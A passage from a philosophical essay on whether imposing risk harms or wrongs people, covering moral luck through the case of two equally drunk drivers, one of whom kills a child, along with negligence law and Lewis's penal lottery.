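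Finkelstein could reply that a guardian who knew only the odds would pay a great deal. And if the machine were truly random, nobody could predict whether the gun would fire. Still, Rowe's example is quite convincing when combined with Bowen's point about Dan. The guardian stops caring about the risk once they learn that the gun won't fire, which suggests that the risk mattered only because of the bullet.

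On Finkelstein's view, a man who makes toast presumably harms each neighbour by about a billionth of a death. This is odd, but a harm that small might be easy to justify. The bigger problem is that a shot with one of the 167 million revolvers would do the same amount of harm, so the view doesn't explain why the shot is so much worse.

### Being a target

In *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017), Adriana Placani makes a narrower claim, which covers only people who raise the probability of harm in order to bring that harm about, without the victim's consent. They treat the victim as a target, and Placani thinks this sets back the victim's interest in dignity, roughly her interest in having others respect her as an equal. In one of her examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a car gets in the way. Placani argues that the mother is already worse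 off, and that the car can't change the moral significance of what her daughter did.

The man with the revolver may not fit this description. Placani distinguishes people who aim at harm from people who aim only at risk, such as the organiser of a drag race who puts obstacles on the track to make it more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A man who plays roulette on a sleeper for the thrill is more like the organiser. Placani allows that reckless acts can also damage a person's dignity, but doesn't try to say which ones do. Still, the insult to the sleeper probably doesn't depend on whether the man hoped the gun would fire.

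In Rowe's objection, Beth loads a gun with a blank that she reasonably believes is a live bullet. She spins the cylinder and fires at Adam, intending to kill him. The blank would not hurt him even if it went off. Beth has wronged Adam and perhaps affronted his dignity, but he was never at any objective risk. Rowe concludes that if anything harmed Adam, it was Beth's wrongful act and not a risk.

This leaves much of what Placani says about such people intact. It means only that the sleeper's complaint would be about the man's contempt for her life, whatever the true odds were. Bowen's objection is more damaging. He thinks exposing people to risk is disrespectful because we already owe it to them not to do it. If so, the disrespect can't explain why we owe it to them.

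Placani's view easily accounts for the toast case, because the man at the toaster isn't aiming at anybody. It is less clear what she should say about someone who tries to kill the sleeper with one of the 167 million revolvers, since she counts only "non-trivial" increases in the likelihood of harm.

Perry denies that risk is a harm, though he accepts that imposing a risk can be wrong. As Placani explains his position, a setback to an interest is a harm only if the interest is a core one, such as life, health or freedom from severe pain. Our interest in not being at risk of injury derives from our interest in not being injured, and someone who sets back only the derivative interest hasn't harmed us. Placani objects that Perry assumes without argument that imposing a risk never sets back a core interest. But Perry's list of core interests includes dignity, so they may disagree only about whether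 making someone a target sets back her dignity.

### Safe options

Oberdiek accepts that a pure risk does no material harm, but he thinks it can still reduce a person's autonomy. He relies on Joseph Raz's idea that we need an adequate range of acceptable options to live autonomously. Suppose somebody lays a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in it, walking there is no longer an acceptable option, and enough traps would leave people no freedom of movement.

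A risk could take away an option even if nobody notices it, because people can lose options without knowing it. In one of Bowen's examples, a woman has to choose between two doors that each lead to something valuable. A man has secretly locked one of them, and she happens to choose the other. If autonomy requires a real choice, she has lost some autonomy without noticing. Some philosophers deny that she has lost any, because they think autonomy depends on how a person chooses and not on how many options she has.

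The sleeper is a harder case for Oberdiek, because she isn't choosing anything. The shooter might have ended all her future choices, but Bowen points out that risking them is not the same as taking them away. Placani makes a similar objection with a victim in a coma, who has no freedom of movement to lose. Bowen adds babies and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease, whose lesser autonomy doesn't make shooting at them any less serious.

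Even when the victim is awake, the loss of autonomy seems to be the wrong thing to complain about. Oberdiek describes a bullet that passes so close to the victim's head that one move to the left would have killed her. Placani replies that she would be troubled that somebody tried to kill her, not that she had temporarily lost the option of moving left.

Rowe thinks the comparison with traps also fails. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, Oberdiek judges risks by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and he criticises Thomson for relying on the actual facts. By Oberdiek's standard, Beth's blank exposes Adam to a one-in-six risk. But a trap makes a path dangerous, while Beth's belief about her gun has no effect on the bench where Adam is sitting. The empty chamber raises much the same problem, since the sleeper could have moved anywhere in her bed without being any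 less safe.

Oberdiek's account works better for lasting hazards, such as minefields, which take options away from people whether or not anyone gets hurt. It also sensibly implies that people who make toast don't wrong their neighbours, because the neighbours have as many acceptable options as before.

### A right against risk

Even if the shooter didn't harm the sleeper, he may have wronged her by infringing a right. Heidi Hurd, however, denies that imposing a risk can be a wrong in itself. She argues, in a passage that Placani quotes, that "to risk is to risk a wrong", so it would be circular to call the risking itself the wrong. In *Negligence in the Air*, she and Michael Moore also attack the related legal idea that people are negligent only with respect to the particular persons and harms that make their conduct too risky.

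Placani answers the charge of circularity by distinguishing the wrong of aiming at a death from the wrong of causing it. A simpler answer may be that the shooter risked a death, since we can explain what a death is without mentioning risks or wrongs. If we accept Hurd's argument, the shooter could still be to blame for his willingness to kill, even if he had not yet wronged anybody.

The blog post *The Morality of Risk and Harm* suggests that the question is confused, because risk matters when we are deciding what to do, and once we know what happened, only the consequences are left to deal with. But a sleeper who learned about the shot would have a complaint about the risk the shooter had imposed, not about any consequence.

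The simplest proposal is a right against any risk of harm, but it raises Nozick's worry that such a right would forbid driving, and the same worry extends to making toast. Thomson saw the appeal of a right against risk but concluded that there isn't one.

Perhaps the right covers only risks above some threshold. Martin Smith supposes the threshold is one in 500,000. A man who picks his revolver from 100,000, only one of them loaded, has one chance in 600,000 of killing the sleeper, so he would infringe no right. With a threshold, people could also avoid infringing rights by spreading a risk over more people. Suppose a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning his neighbour, or in a river, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of poisoning each of the million people downstream. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping it in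 the pond infringes anyone's rights. But the chance that dumping it in the river poisons at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

David McCarthy therefore defends a right against every risk, however small, which good enough reasons can override, like the prima facie right in the bridge case. Other rights seem to work this way. If you will die without someone else's drug and have no time to ask for it, you may take it. On this view, driving infringes many people's rights but is still permissible. Martin Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, because wanting toast instead of bread isn't the sort of reason that could justify infringing anybody's rights.

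McCarthy also has to explain why a one-in-a-billion game of roulette is so much worse than making toast, which also puts a neighbour at risk. He says that the shooter intends to impose a risk, while the man using the toaster only foresees one. Martin Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken, and who plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour because someone offers him a slice of toast to do it. He wants only the toast, but what he does is hardly better than playing for the thrill. Now suppose that another man switches on his toaster purely in the hope of endangering his neighbour. He is malicious, but the neighbour couldn't justifiably break his fingers to stop him.

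Martin Smith's own solution is to add a second measure of risk, "normic" risk, which is higher the less special explanation the harm would need. If the toast killed the neighbour, people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak, and why nobody put the fire out. If the revolver went off, no special explanation would be needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was as normal for it to be in that one as in any other. Normic risk is therefore as high as it can be in roulette, however many revolvers there are, and very low for toast. A right against high normic risk would forbid the roulette and allow the toast. It would presumably allow careful driving too, since a fatal crash usually has some special explanation, such as ice or a burst tyre.

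The proposal implies that street lamps could infringe people's rights even if they were much safer than the lamps they replaced. Suppose the new lamps have a truly random component that will electrocute a passer-by once in a billion nights, while the old ones killed people much more often, but only when something broke. A death from the new lamps would need no special explanation, so their normic risk is high, while the old lamps' is low. Martin Smith could say that safety justifies infringing the right, and he doesn't want normic risk to replace probability for every purpose. Still, it is hard to believe that people have any right against the safer lamps that they didn't have against the old ones.

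Bowen suggests that we may have rights not only against harm but also against being in a position where others could easily have harmed us. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone could easily fall, even if it never does. The sleeper was in a similar position, because a small difference in how the cylinder stopped would have killed her. Such a right would explain why the shooter wronged her without treating the risk as a harm. It also seems to allow making toast, as long as the wiring is sound, but the view needs an account of which possibilities are close enough to count.

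### The wrong of killing

Most people would say the shot was wrong because the shooter could have killed her. Thomson saw a difficulty with this answer. The shooter didn't kill her, so there was no killing that could explain why his act was wrong. This is partly why philosophers have looked for something else that the risk does to its victim, such as reducing her autonomy.

Tom Parr and Adam Slavny argue that it is wrong to risk killing someone because this raises the probability of whatever would make killing her wrong. If killing the sleeper would be wrong because it would violate her right to life, then pulling the trigger is wrong because it makes that violation more likely. Their account explains why it is worse to risk someone's life than to risk giving her a bruise. It also covers babies and people in comas, since it is wrong to kill them too.

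However, not everything that makes a killing wrong is a matter of chance. Malice, for example, may be part of what makes some killings wrong, but a malicious shooter already has it when he picks up the gun, and pulling the trigger doesn't make it more probable. One way to avoid this problem is to appeal to the general fact that killing is wrong. That fact doesn't depend on whether anyone dies on a particular occasion, so it still holds when the chamber is empty. It can also explain why Beth acted wrongly in firing her blank, since she had reason to think she might be killing Adam.

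The most natural explanation of why the one-in-six shot is wrong seems to be that it might have killed the sleeper, and this doesn't require her to have suffered any harm. If killing wrongs the person who dies, it is natural to think that the shooter also wronged the person he might have killed. But this explanation is incomplete when the risk is very small. The risk of killing someone is a reason against making toast, but such a weak one that the benefits of toast can outweigh it. The risk gives an equally weak reason against firing in the case of the 167 million revolvers, yet the shooter's fun doesn't outweigh it. Something else must make the difference, perhaps his contempt for the sleeper or the normic risk. The sleeper could complain both that he might have killed her and that he used her life for a game, so there is no need to choose a single explanation.

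### If the gun had fired

Most of these accounts make the shot wrong whether or not it kills the sleeper. They disagree about what her death would have added.

| Account | One-in-six shot, empty chamber | One-in-a-billion toast, no fire | What a death would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thwarts a preference (Finkelstein) | Harms the sleeper | Harms the neighbour minutely | A greater harm, which absorbs the first |
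| Aiming at harm damages dignity (Placani) | Harms and wrongs her if the man aims to kill | No harm or wrong | A greater harm, which absorbs the first |
| Risk removes safe options (Oberdiek) | Doubtful, since she is asleep | Probably no wrong | A material harm |
| Right against every risk (McCarthy) | Infringes her right | Infringes the neighbour's right, but permissibly | Infringement of a second right |
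| Right against high normic risk (Martin Smith) | Infringes her right | Infringes no right | Infringement of a second right |
| Rights depend on the evidence | Violates her right | Violates no right | No further wrong |
| Wrongness derives from that of killing (Parr and Slavny) | Wrong | A slight reason against, easily outweighed | A second wrong |
| Risking is not a wrong (Hurd) | No wrong | No wrong | The only wrong |

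If people have both a right against risk and a right not to be killed, the man who pulls the trigger infringes the first whether or not the gun goes off, and infringes the second as well if it does. Seth Lazar argues in *Risky Killing* (2017) that the two rights are also connected, because the risk makes the violation worse when the harm occurs.

Bowen mentions another view, on which the evidence determines what rights people have. The evidence is the same whether or not the gun goes off, so the sleeper's death would be a terrible loss but not an additional wrong. By contrast, if risking can't be a wrong, as Hurd argues, the shooter wrongs the sleeper only if the gun goes off.

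Thomson thought that causing a harm could be wrong even when imposing the risk was permissible. In her example, she turns on her stove and by accident causes her neighbour's death. She claimed that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. One objection is that she caused the death by turning on the stove, so she can't have been permitted to turn it on if she ought not to have caused the death. Still, Thomson's position fits the way someone might feel after such an accident. They could think that they had done something terrible without thinking that they should have left the stove off.

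Negligence law gives the outcome even more importance. Under a rule that Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry challenge in *Negligence Without Harm* (2022), a person who carelessly exposes someone else to a risk owes nothing unless harm follows. If Finkelstein is right that risk is itself a harm, there would be a case for compensating people for risks that never lead to injury, but the sums could be strange. Suppose a court valued a life at £2 million and made people pay the expected value of any risk they imposed. The sleeper could claim about £333,000, and the man with the toaster would owe his neighbour a fifth of a penny.

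## Two drunk drivers, one of whom kills a child

Philosophers usually examine whether a death makes imposing a risk more wrong by comparing two people who take the same risk and have different luck. In *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, Frick describes two drunk drivers, Lara and Ursula, who are equally intoxicated and equally indifferent to everyone else on the road. Each has a 98% chance of getting home without incident and a 2% chance of killing someone. Lara gets home without incident, but Ursula runs over and kills a child.

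Nobody in this debate thinks that Lara's safe arrival excuses her. The disagreement is about whether Ursula deserves more blame than Lara does. Most people behave as if she does. Ursula will probably face prosecution for the death and may never forgive herself, while Lara can promise herself not to do it again and get on with her life. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, argued that such reactions conflict with something else that most of us believe. We can set out the conflict as three claims:

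- We may assess people morally only for what is within their control, so two people who differ only in matters beyond their control deserve the same assessment.
- Lara and Ursula differ only in matters beyond their control.
- Ursula deserves a worse assessment than Lara.

These three claims cannot all be true. Philosophers call the claim about control the control principle, and many ordinary excuses seem to rely on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), a woman steps on your toes, and you stop blaming her when you find out that somebody pushed her. "Luck" in this debate means anything outside a person's control, however likely it was. Lara's safe arrival was lucky in this sense, although the odds were 49 to 1 in her favour. Luck in how an action turns out is called resultant luck, and the dispute is about whether it can affect what people deserve.

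Nagel thought luck in outcomes affects our moral judgments everywhere. A driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked will blame himself only slightly if nothing happens, but far more if a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing up the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Nagel used this example to show that we don't just change our standards after the event, since we can say beforehand how our verdict will depend on the result. But the parent may be thinking mainly about how terrible the loss would be rather than how much blame they would deserve.

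Nagel also suggested that a person's overall culpability seems to correspond to their fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This works for a careful lorry driver who kills a child, because no fault means no culpability, however bad the result. Taken literally, though, it means Lara isn't culpable at all, because nothing happened. Nagel can't have meant that, because he thought a drunk driver who hurts nobody should still reproach himself, though much less severely.

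Nagel didn't reject any of the three claims, and he believed that in a sense the problem has no solution. He argued against treating the drivers as a counterexample to the control principle, because the principle isn't just a generalisation from a few easy cases. Each time we notice something else that a person couldn't control, it seems wrong to hold it against them.

Adam Smith had described much the same conflict more than two centuries earlier in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. He wrote that praise or blame could attach to the intention behind an action, the movement of the body, or the consequences, but that only the intention can ultimately deserve either. He thought everyone accepts this in the abstract, but that in particular cases the actual consequences nearly always affect how much merit or demerit we see. He traced this habit to the resentment that pain provokes, which we briefly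 feel even towards a stone that hurts us.

### Luck in wrongness and luck in blame

Saying that Ursula did something worse than Lara might just mean that a worse thing happened. In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor compare this to saying that one earthquake was worse than another because it killed more people. Both claims assess events and imply nothing about what anyone deserves.

It could also mean that Ursula's act was wrong in a way that Lara's wasn't. Both drivers acted wrongly in the evidence-relative sense, but if the facts include actual results, only Ursula's drive was clearly wrong in the fact-relative sense.

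Objectivists can accept this kind of luck because a person can act wrongly without being to blame, like the man who took the wrong jacket from the cloakroom. Enoch and Marmor add a third driver, Cynthia, who drives as cautiously as possible and kills a pedestrian who crosses the road unexpectedly. An objectivist may say that Cynthia was wrong to set out that evening, but nobody thinks she deserves blame. Luck seriously challenges the control principle only if it affects blameworthiness, which is what most of the debate is about.

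### The case for equal blame

Michael Zimmerman, who defends the prospective view of obligation, also denies that resultant luck affects how blameworthy people are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the scope of someone's responsibility from its degree. Ursula is responsible for more things than Lara, because she caused a death as well as driving drunk, but she isn't responsible to a greater degree.

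Peels, in *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, describes two people who shoot at a target, knowing that two young girls are playing nearby. One of the girls comes out of the bushes and the first shooter's bullet kills her, while the other's hits only the target. Only the first shooter is to blame for killing a girl, but both are equally blameworthy because they took the same risk.

Ursula made no further choice between getting into the car and hitting the child, so it is hard to see where any additional fault could come from. Being to blame for more things does usually make a person more to blame. If Lara had also stolen the car, for example, she would deserve more blame than for driving drunk alone, because she would have chosen to do a further thing.

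Matthew Talbert (2024) supports the same conclusion with an argument about causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Two assassins shoot a man, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Two others shoot a tougher man, who dies only because both bullets hit him. Philosophers disagree about which pair contributed more to the death they caused, and the answer depends on which theory of causation is correct. But nobody would change their mind about how much blame the assassins deserve because they had adopted a new theory of causation. Talbert concludes that how much people contribute to an outcome doesn't affect how blameworthy they are. Since the outcome could matter only through their contribution, it doesn't matter either. A defender of resultant luck could answer that it matters whether a person caused a death, but not how much they contributed to it. That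 would preserve the judgment about Ursula, though it seems odd to care so much about whether she contributed and not at all about how much.

Andrew Khoury follows Adam Smith in locating blame in the will. On this view, we really blame people for what they intend or try to do, or in the drivers' case perhaps for what they are willing to risk, and what happens on the road doesn't affect that. One objection is that luck affects the will too. Joel Feinberg pointed out that a coughing fit can interrupt a decision just as something can deflect a bullet.

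Enoch and Marmor mostly try to explain why the drivers seem to differ. They separate blameworthiness from what they call blame-related reactions, such as punishment, anger and remorse. How we should react to a person depends partly on how much blame they deserve, but a court may also consider deterrence, and a friend may consider whether getting angry would do any good. So we might be right to treat Ursula more harshly than Lara even if they are equally blameworthy.

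They add that we rarely know exactly how recklessly someone drove, and a crash is evidence that they were more reckless. Frick describes another driver, Rita, who is so drunk that she has a 40% chance of killing someone. Suppose we know only that a driver is like either Ursula or Rita, and we think the two are equally likely. If the driver kills someone, the probability that she is like Rita rises from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%. If she gets home safely, it falls to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98), or about 38%.

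This explains much of everyday blame, but it can't explain our reaction to Lara and Ursula, because we know that they were equally drunk. Better evidence, such as a breath test, would make the crash nearly irrelevant in real cases too. Enoch and Marmor accept that other evidence can outweigh the accident, and might even show that a lucky driver was more reckless. People may still react from habit when the evidence is complete. Experiments suggest that people who compare two such drivers side by side mostly blame them equally.

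### The case for blaming Ursula more

Michael Moore argues from our reactions. We resent people more when they cause harm, we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves, and when we make a decision, we feel that its consequences matter to its moral quality. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also thinks the control principle appeals to us because of a confusion. When we say that morality shouldn't depend on luck, we have freak events in mind. We wouldn't ordinarily say that a gunman who shoots someone was lucky, or wasn't in control of what he did, just because he couldn't control whether a hurricane would deflect the bullet.

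On that reasoning, Ursula is the unusual driver. She had a 2% chance of killing someone, so a drive like hers would normally end without a death, though nobody would call the death a freak event. In any case, the intuition behind equal blame doesn't seem to depend on how unlikely the outcome was. If each driver had tossed a coin to decide whether to run over a child, the one who didn't hit a child would hardly seem a better person than the one who did.

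Michael Otsuka replaces the control principle with one that fits the drivers better. In his view, a person can be blameworthy only if she had enough control to avoid blame entirely. Cynthia had already done everything a careful driver could do, so the death can't make her blameworthy. Ursula could have avoided blame by leaving her car at the party, but once she chose to risk other people's lives, the result could make her more or less to blame. This explains why bad luck seems to count against her and not against Cynthia, and why she can't complain that it is unfair to hold the death against her. It doesn't explain why her fault would be greater than Lara's. Someone who bets his savings on a horse and loses has no right to complain either, but he was no more foolish than someone who bet the same amount at the same odds and won.

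According to Frick, defenders of resultant luck share a "parochialism about outcomes". They give disproportionate weight to the outcome that occurred and play down the others that might have occurred. They needn't ignore the others altogether. Rita and Lara both get home safely, but a defender can agree that Rita is more blameworthy because she put people at much greater risk. The defender can still blame Ursula more than Rita.

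| Driver | Risk of killing someone | What happened | Blame if only fault counts | Blame if the outcome weighs heavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rita | 40% | She got home | Most | Less than Ursula |
| Ursula | 2% | She killed a child | Same as Lara | Most |
| Lara | 2% | She got home | Same as Ursula | Less than Rita |
| Cynthia | Very small, despite every care | She killed a pedestrian | None | None |

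Rita was twenty times as likely as Ursula to kill someone, so it is hard to believe that she deserves less blame. If we had to let one of them drive again, most of us would choose Ursula. Someone who thinks Rita deserves less blame can reply that this choice shows only which of them is more dangerous, and that blame is about what people have done. But Rita had already driven with a 40% chance of killing somebody, so taking that risk is part of what she has done.

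### Whether the denial spreads to everything else

Robert Hartman and Moore have another argument against equal blame. If luck on the road can't affect what Ursula deserves, it seems other kinds of luck shouldn't affect it either. Nagel describes a concentration camp officer who might have led a harmless life under a different government, and a man living quietly in Argentina who might have become such an officer if he had stayed in Germany. Neither man controlled the circumstances he faced. People also don't choose the temperaments they start with, or the earlier causes of their decisions. Nagel says that if we subtract everything a person didn't control, the area left for moral judgment seems to shrink to "an extensionless point".

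Hartman therefore thinks that anyone who wants to go on blaming people has to accept some moral luck, and then has no good reason to make an exception for results. He compares three would-be murderers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who all have the same plan. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird gets in the way of the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills her victim. Hartman holds that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only luck separates them. Since only luck separates Off-Target from Bulls-Eye too, he concludes that Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

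Many people will doubt that Sneezy is less to blame than Off-Target, because she had formed the same plan and was about to carry it out. The camp officer and the man in Argentina are a more convincing example of luck affecting blame, but they are less like the two drivers, because the officer did terrible things and the other man may never have had a cruel thought. Dana Nelkin argues from this contrast that the comparison fails, because when two people's minds and actions are as alike as Lara's and Ursula's, we no longer feel sure that they differ in blame.

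David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, makes a distinction that supports her. If two people would both give in to temptation but only one of them meets it, they come to differ in what they are like and how they act. Two people who fire at their enemies with the same determination don't differ in either way if one hits and the other misses. Luck in circumstances can affect what a person does, while resultant luck affects only what happens afterwards. The boundary isn't always clear, since "results" might begin after the decision, after the muscles move or after the bullet leaves the gun. But on any of these answers, the child steps into the road after Ursula chooses to drive drunk.

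Zimmerman takes the other route and extends the denial beyond outcomes. In his example, George shoots Henry, and Georg doesn't shoot Henrik only because he is too timid, too thick-skinned to mind Henrik's insults, or too deaf to hear them. If Georg would freely have killed Henrik otherwise, Zimmerman thinks he is as blameworthy as George, even though there is nothing he is to blame *for*. This is consistent, but most people would find it incredible. It makes each of us guilty of every crime we would have committed had our lives gone differently. Nathan Hanna imagines Jenny, who grew up in an idyllic, isolated society and never learned to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated under a regime like the Nazis', but she hardly seems as culpable as a real collaborator.

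Enoch and Marmor think that doubt about what people like Jenny would have done explains much of our leniency towards them. In their example, Green and White each decide to kill Orange, and Green does it first. White may be just as bad as Green, but we will never know for sure that he would have gone through with it. They point out that we condemn people more the closer they come to acting, as we would expect if we were judging them by what they would have done, because the evidence of that improves as they get closer. This helps explain our leniency towards White, but not towards Jenny, because we know from Hanna's case what Jenny would have done.

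People who believe in equal blame don't have to go as far as Zimmerman, because they can rely on a narrower principle than Nagel's, that nothing that happens after a person has finished acting can change how much blame she deserves for the act. This principle allows circumstances and character to matter, and it has some support apart from any general theory of control. David Enoch has compared blame with our assessment of a basketball coach choosing a player for the last shot of a tied game. We assess the coach by how well she judged the odds, not by whether the ball went in. Bernard Williams denied that decisions are always like this, and thought that success could justify a painter who deserts his family. But the narrower principle seems right for the drivers, who weren't trying to achieve anything that could have justified the risk.

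### What Ursula owes that Lara doesn't

Ursula and Lara are equally at fault, but their moral positions differ, mainly because of what happened to other people. Frick distinguishes acting wrongly, which is a fact about the agent, from wronging someone, which is something an agent does to another person. Both drivers arguably wronged the people along their routes by putting them at risk, but Ursula also violated a child's right not to be harmed, which is a far more serious wrong.

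Frick uses this to weaken the puzzle. Some philosophers, including Susan Wolf and Judith Jarvis Thomson, take blameworthiness to depend only on how badly a person behaved. On their view, Lara and Ursula are equally blameworthy, even though the child's parents have more reason to resent Ursula because of what she did to their child. Other philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, hold that being blameworthy is simply being a fitting object of reactions like resentment. On their view, Ursula is more blameworthy, but Frick thinks the control principle still holds because we aren't judging her to be worse as an agent.

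He tests this with two sets of parents. Ursula killed one couple's daughter, Ute, while Rita exposed another couple's son, Richard, to a far greater risk but didn't hit him. If resentment should depend only on the driver's attitude, Richard's parents should resent Rita more than Ute's parents resent Ursula, which seems plainly wrong. Grief might explain some of the difference, but Ute's parents feel more than grief, because someone's recklessness killed their daughter.

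This account seems right that much of the dispute about blame is about what the word means. Its claim about wronging is less secure. If the evidence determines what rights people have, as one view of pure risk holds, the child's death was a terrible loss but not a further wrong. That is hard to reconcile with what we would expect Ursula to say to the parents, since it would be grotesque for her to apologize only for having driven dangerously near their daughter.

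We would also expect her to feel something that Lara needn't feel. Williams called it agent-regret, and his example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders may be horrified, but the driver has a special relation to the death that remains even when people point out that it wasn't his fault. We would probably try to comfort him, but think less of him if he were comforted too easily.

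Enoch and Marmor agree that a driver who has killed someone should feel this way, but they deny that the feeling shows he is more to blame. They think agent-regret comes partly from reasonable doubts about whether one could have been more careful. To remove those doubts, they imagine a case in which a hundred people will die unless you pull the right one of two handles. You know nothing about the handles and can pull only one. You guess wrong, and they die. You know you did nothing wrong, and Enoch and Marmor suggest that it would be irrational to reproach yourself.

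That may be true of self-reproach, but the example isn't a fair test of agent-regret, because the person at the handles failed to save people who would have died anyway, whereas the lorry driver killed someone who would have lived. We can change the example so that nobody is in danger until you pull a handle, and you have every assurance that both handles are harmless. Many people would feel terrible about pulling the handle that killed a hundred people, even if they were certain they couldn't have known.

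Wolf suggests that there is an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions even when one isn't to blame for them. Like generosity, it involves being willing to give more than justice requires. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, goes further and argues that people can have real responsibilities for bad outcomes without being at fault. In an example he borrows from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, a pedestrian darts into the road and a driver hits him, purely because of the pedestrian's mistake. The driver must still stop, send for an ambulance and give what help he can. A passer-by should help too, but Adams thinks the duty falls more clearly and more strictly on the driver, as an extension of his existing duty to protect others from his driving.

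Adams argues that such responsibilities are possible because it is often right to *risk* an outcome that it would be wrong to *choose*. We can't live without imposing risks, and other people tolerate this partly because we accept some of the burden when things go wrong. Adams calls accepting this burden "owning" a risk. It is also unfair for a person who hopes to gain from a risk to leave others to bear all the losses.

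He leaves aside whether a bad outcome makes a person who was at fault more blameworthy. But if even a faultless driver has duties after an accident, Ursula surely has them too. She should help the child if she can, apologise to the parents, and compensate them as far as possible. Lara has none of these duties, but that difference doesn't require Ursula to be more at fault than Lara.

Insurance illustrates the difference between blame and compensation. Adams notes that drivers can pay a company to take over much of the cost of the accidents they cause, and that this is a fair trade, not a bribe to escape punishment. If fifty drivers each run a 2% risk of killing someone, on average one of them will do so. If the damages for a death are £2 million and each driver pays £40,000 into a common fund, the fund will cover the expected damages, and the lucky drivers will pay as much as the unlucky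 one. Insurance can therefore take most of the luck out of what drivers pay without reducing the compensation for the people they injure, but drivers could not share out an apology in the same way.

Responsibility without fault may also have harsher consequences. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, discusses a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save himself only by throwing a grenade at the car, which will kill the driver. Jeff McMahan and others hold that he may do so without wronging her, because she chose an activity she knew carried a tiny risk of killing someone. They think the case is different when a man flips a light switch in his hall and, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, this would send a lethal flash through the house next door. He had no reason to think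 he was putting anyone at risk.

Burri accepts that driving differs from turning on a light, since drivers have duties of care and people turning on a light have no comparable duties. But she denies that choosing a risky activity is enough to make the driver liable to be killed. Society can attach various burdens to a risk, and it needs independent moral reasons for choosing one of them. She suggests that a person becomes liable to defensive killing through fault. This seems more plausible than McMahan's view, because a duty to call an ambulance or pay into an insurance fund is a modest condition for being allowed to drive, but a duty to die is not.

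### The same drive as two crimes

Criminal law gives much more weight to the difference between Lara and Ursula. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, recklessly putting someone in danger of death is a misdemeanour, while recklessly killing someone is manslaughter, a felony. A police officer who stopped Lara could charge her with endangering others or with drunk driving, but not with homicide. Kadish, in *Foreword*, calls the general rule the "harm doctrine". Under this doctrine, people who intend harm that doesn't occur receive less punishment, and people who are only reckless or negligent often receive none if nobody gets hurt. Kadish notes that nearly all Western legal systems accept the doctrine, but he can find no rational support for it.

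The Code treats luck inconsistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes for at least some offences. A would-be thief may therefore be punished as severely as one who succeeds, while a reckless driver who hits no one is punished much less severely than one who kills someone.

Lewis tried to find a justification for punishing successful crimes more severely than failed attempts. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with the same malice and determination. Dee kills his victim and Dum misses. The law treats Dee as a murderer and gives Dum a short prison sentence, though they seem to deserve the same punishment, to be equally dangerous and to need the same deterrence. Criminals can't decide to attempt a murder without deciding to succeed, so a heavier penalty for success isn't needed to deter successful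 murders in particular.

Lewis considers several familiar defences of punishing successful attempts more severely, and rejects them. It may be prudent to satisfy a public that is angry about a death, but that doesn't make the punishment just. If the aim is to stop criminals from trying again after they miss, the law could punish two attempts more than one. Success is some evidence of a more determined attempt, as a crash is some evidence of worse driving, but Lewis thinks it is far too unreliable. Even if older criminals were on average more determined, and age were better evidence of determination than success is, it would still be unjust to lengthen sentences according to age.

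Lewis proposes that the law already punishes Dee and Dum equally, by putting both through a lottery. He calls a punishment a penal lottery if it exposes the criminal to a risk of harm instead of a certain harm. The Roman army held one openly when it punished a mutinous regiment by executing one soldier in ten. On Lewis's account, present law holds a disguised lottery, which the criminal enters by shooting. The path of the bullet is the draw, and the criminal receives the heavier sentence if his victim dies. His risk of the worst punishment is therefore similar to the risk of death he imposed on his victim.

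Lewis writes about attempted murder, but the idea carries over to drunk driving. Suppose a drunk driver who kills someone gets ten years in prison and one who hurts nobody gets none. Ignoring the chance of escaping detection, Lara and Ursula each ran a 2% risk of ten years in prison, an expected sentence of about ten weeks. Rita ran a 40% risk, an expected sentence of four years. The lottery therefore gives the worst odds to the person who imposed the greatest risk, without anyone having to measure that risk.

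Lewis argues both sides of whether this counts as equal treatment. Everyone faces the same odds, and the court follows the same plan whatever happens. On the other hand, one person goes free while another dies or goes to prison, and the state itself subjects them to chance. He concludes that the present practice is exactly as just as an open lottery would be. He suspects that neither is just enough, though he finds it surprisingly hard to explain why.

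A court could easily hold an open lottery for the two drivers. Lara and Ursula would each draw a card from a pack of fifty, one of which meant ten years in prison. Lara might draw that card and go to prison, while Ursula, who had killed a child, went home. Most people would be outraged, although the odds would be the same as they were on the road. The lottery may be the best justification available for the present law, but it probably isn't why people support it. They seem to think the longer sentence should go to the person who killed the child, whether because she deserves it or because the child's family is owed it.

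## Experiments on how people judge lucky and unlucky risk-takers

Both sides of the dispute about Lara and Ursula appeal to what people ordinarily think. Nagel assumed that we blame the driver who kills a child more than the one who gets home safely, and Moore treated such reactions as evidence that she really is more blameworthy. Psychologists have tested whether people react this way and found that it depends largely on whether they hear about one risk-taker or two.

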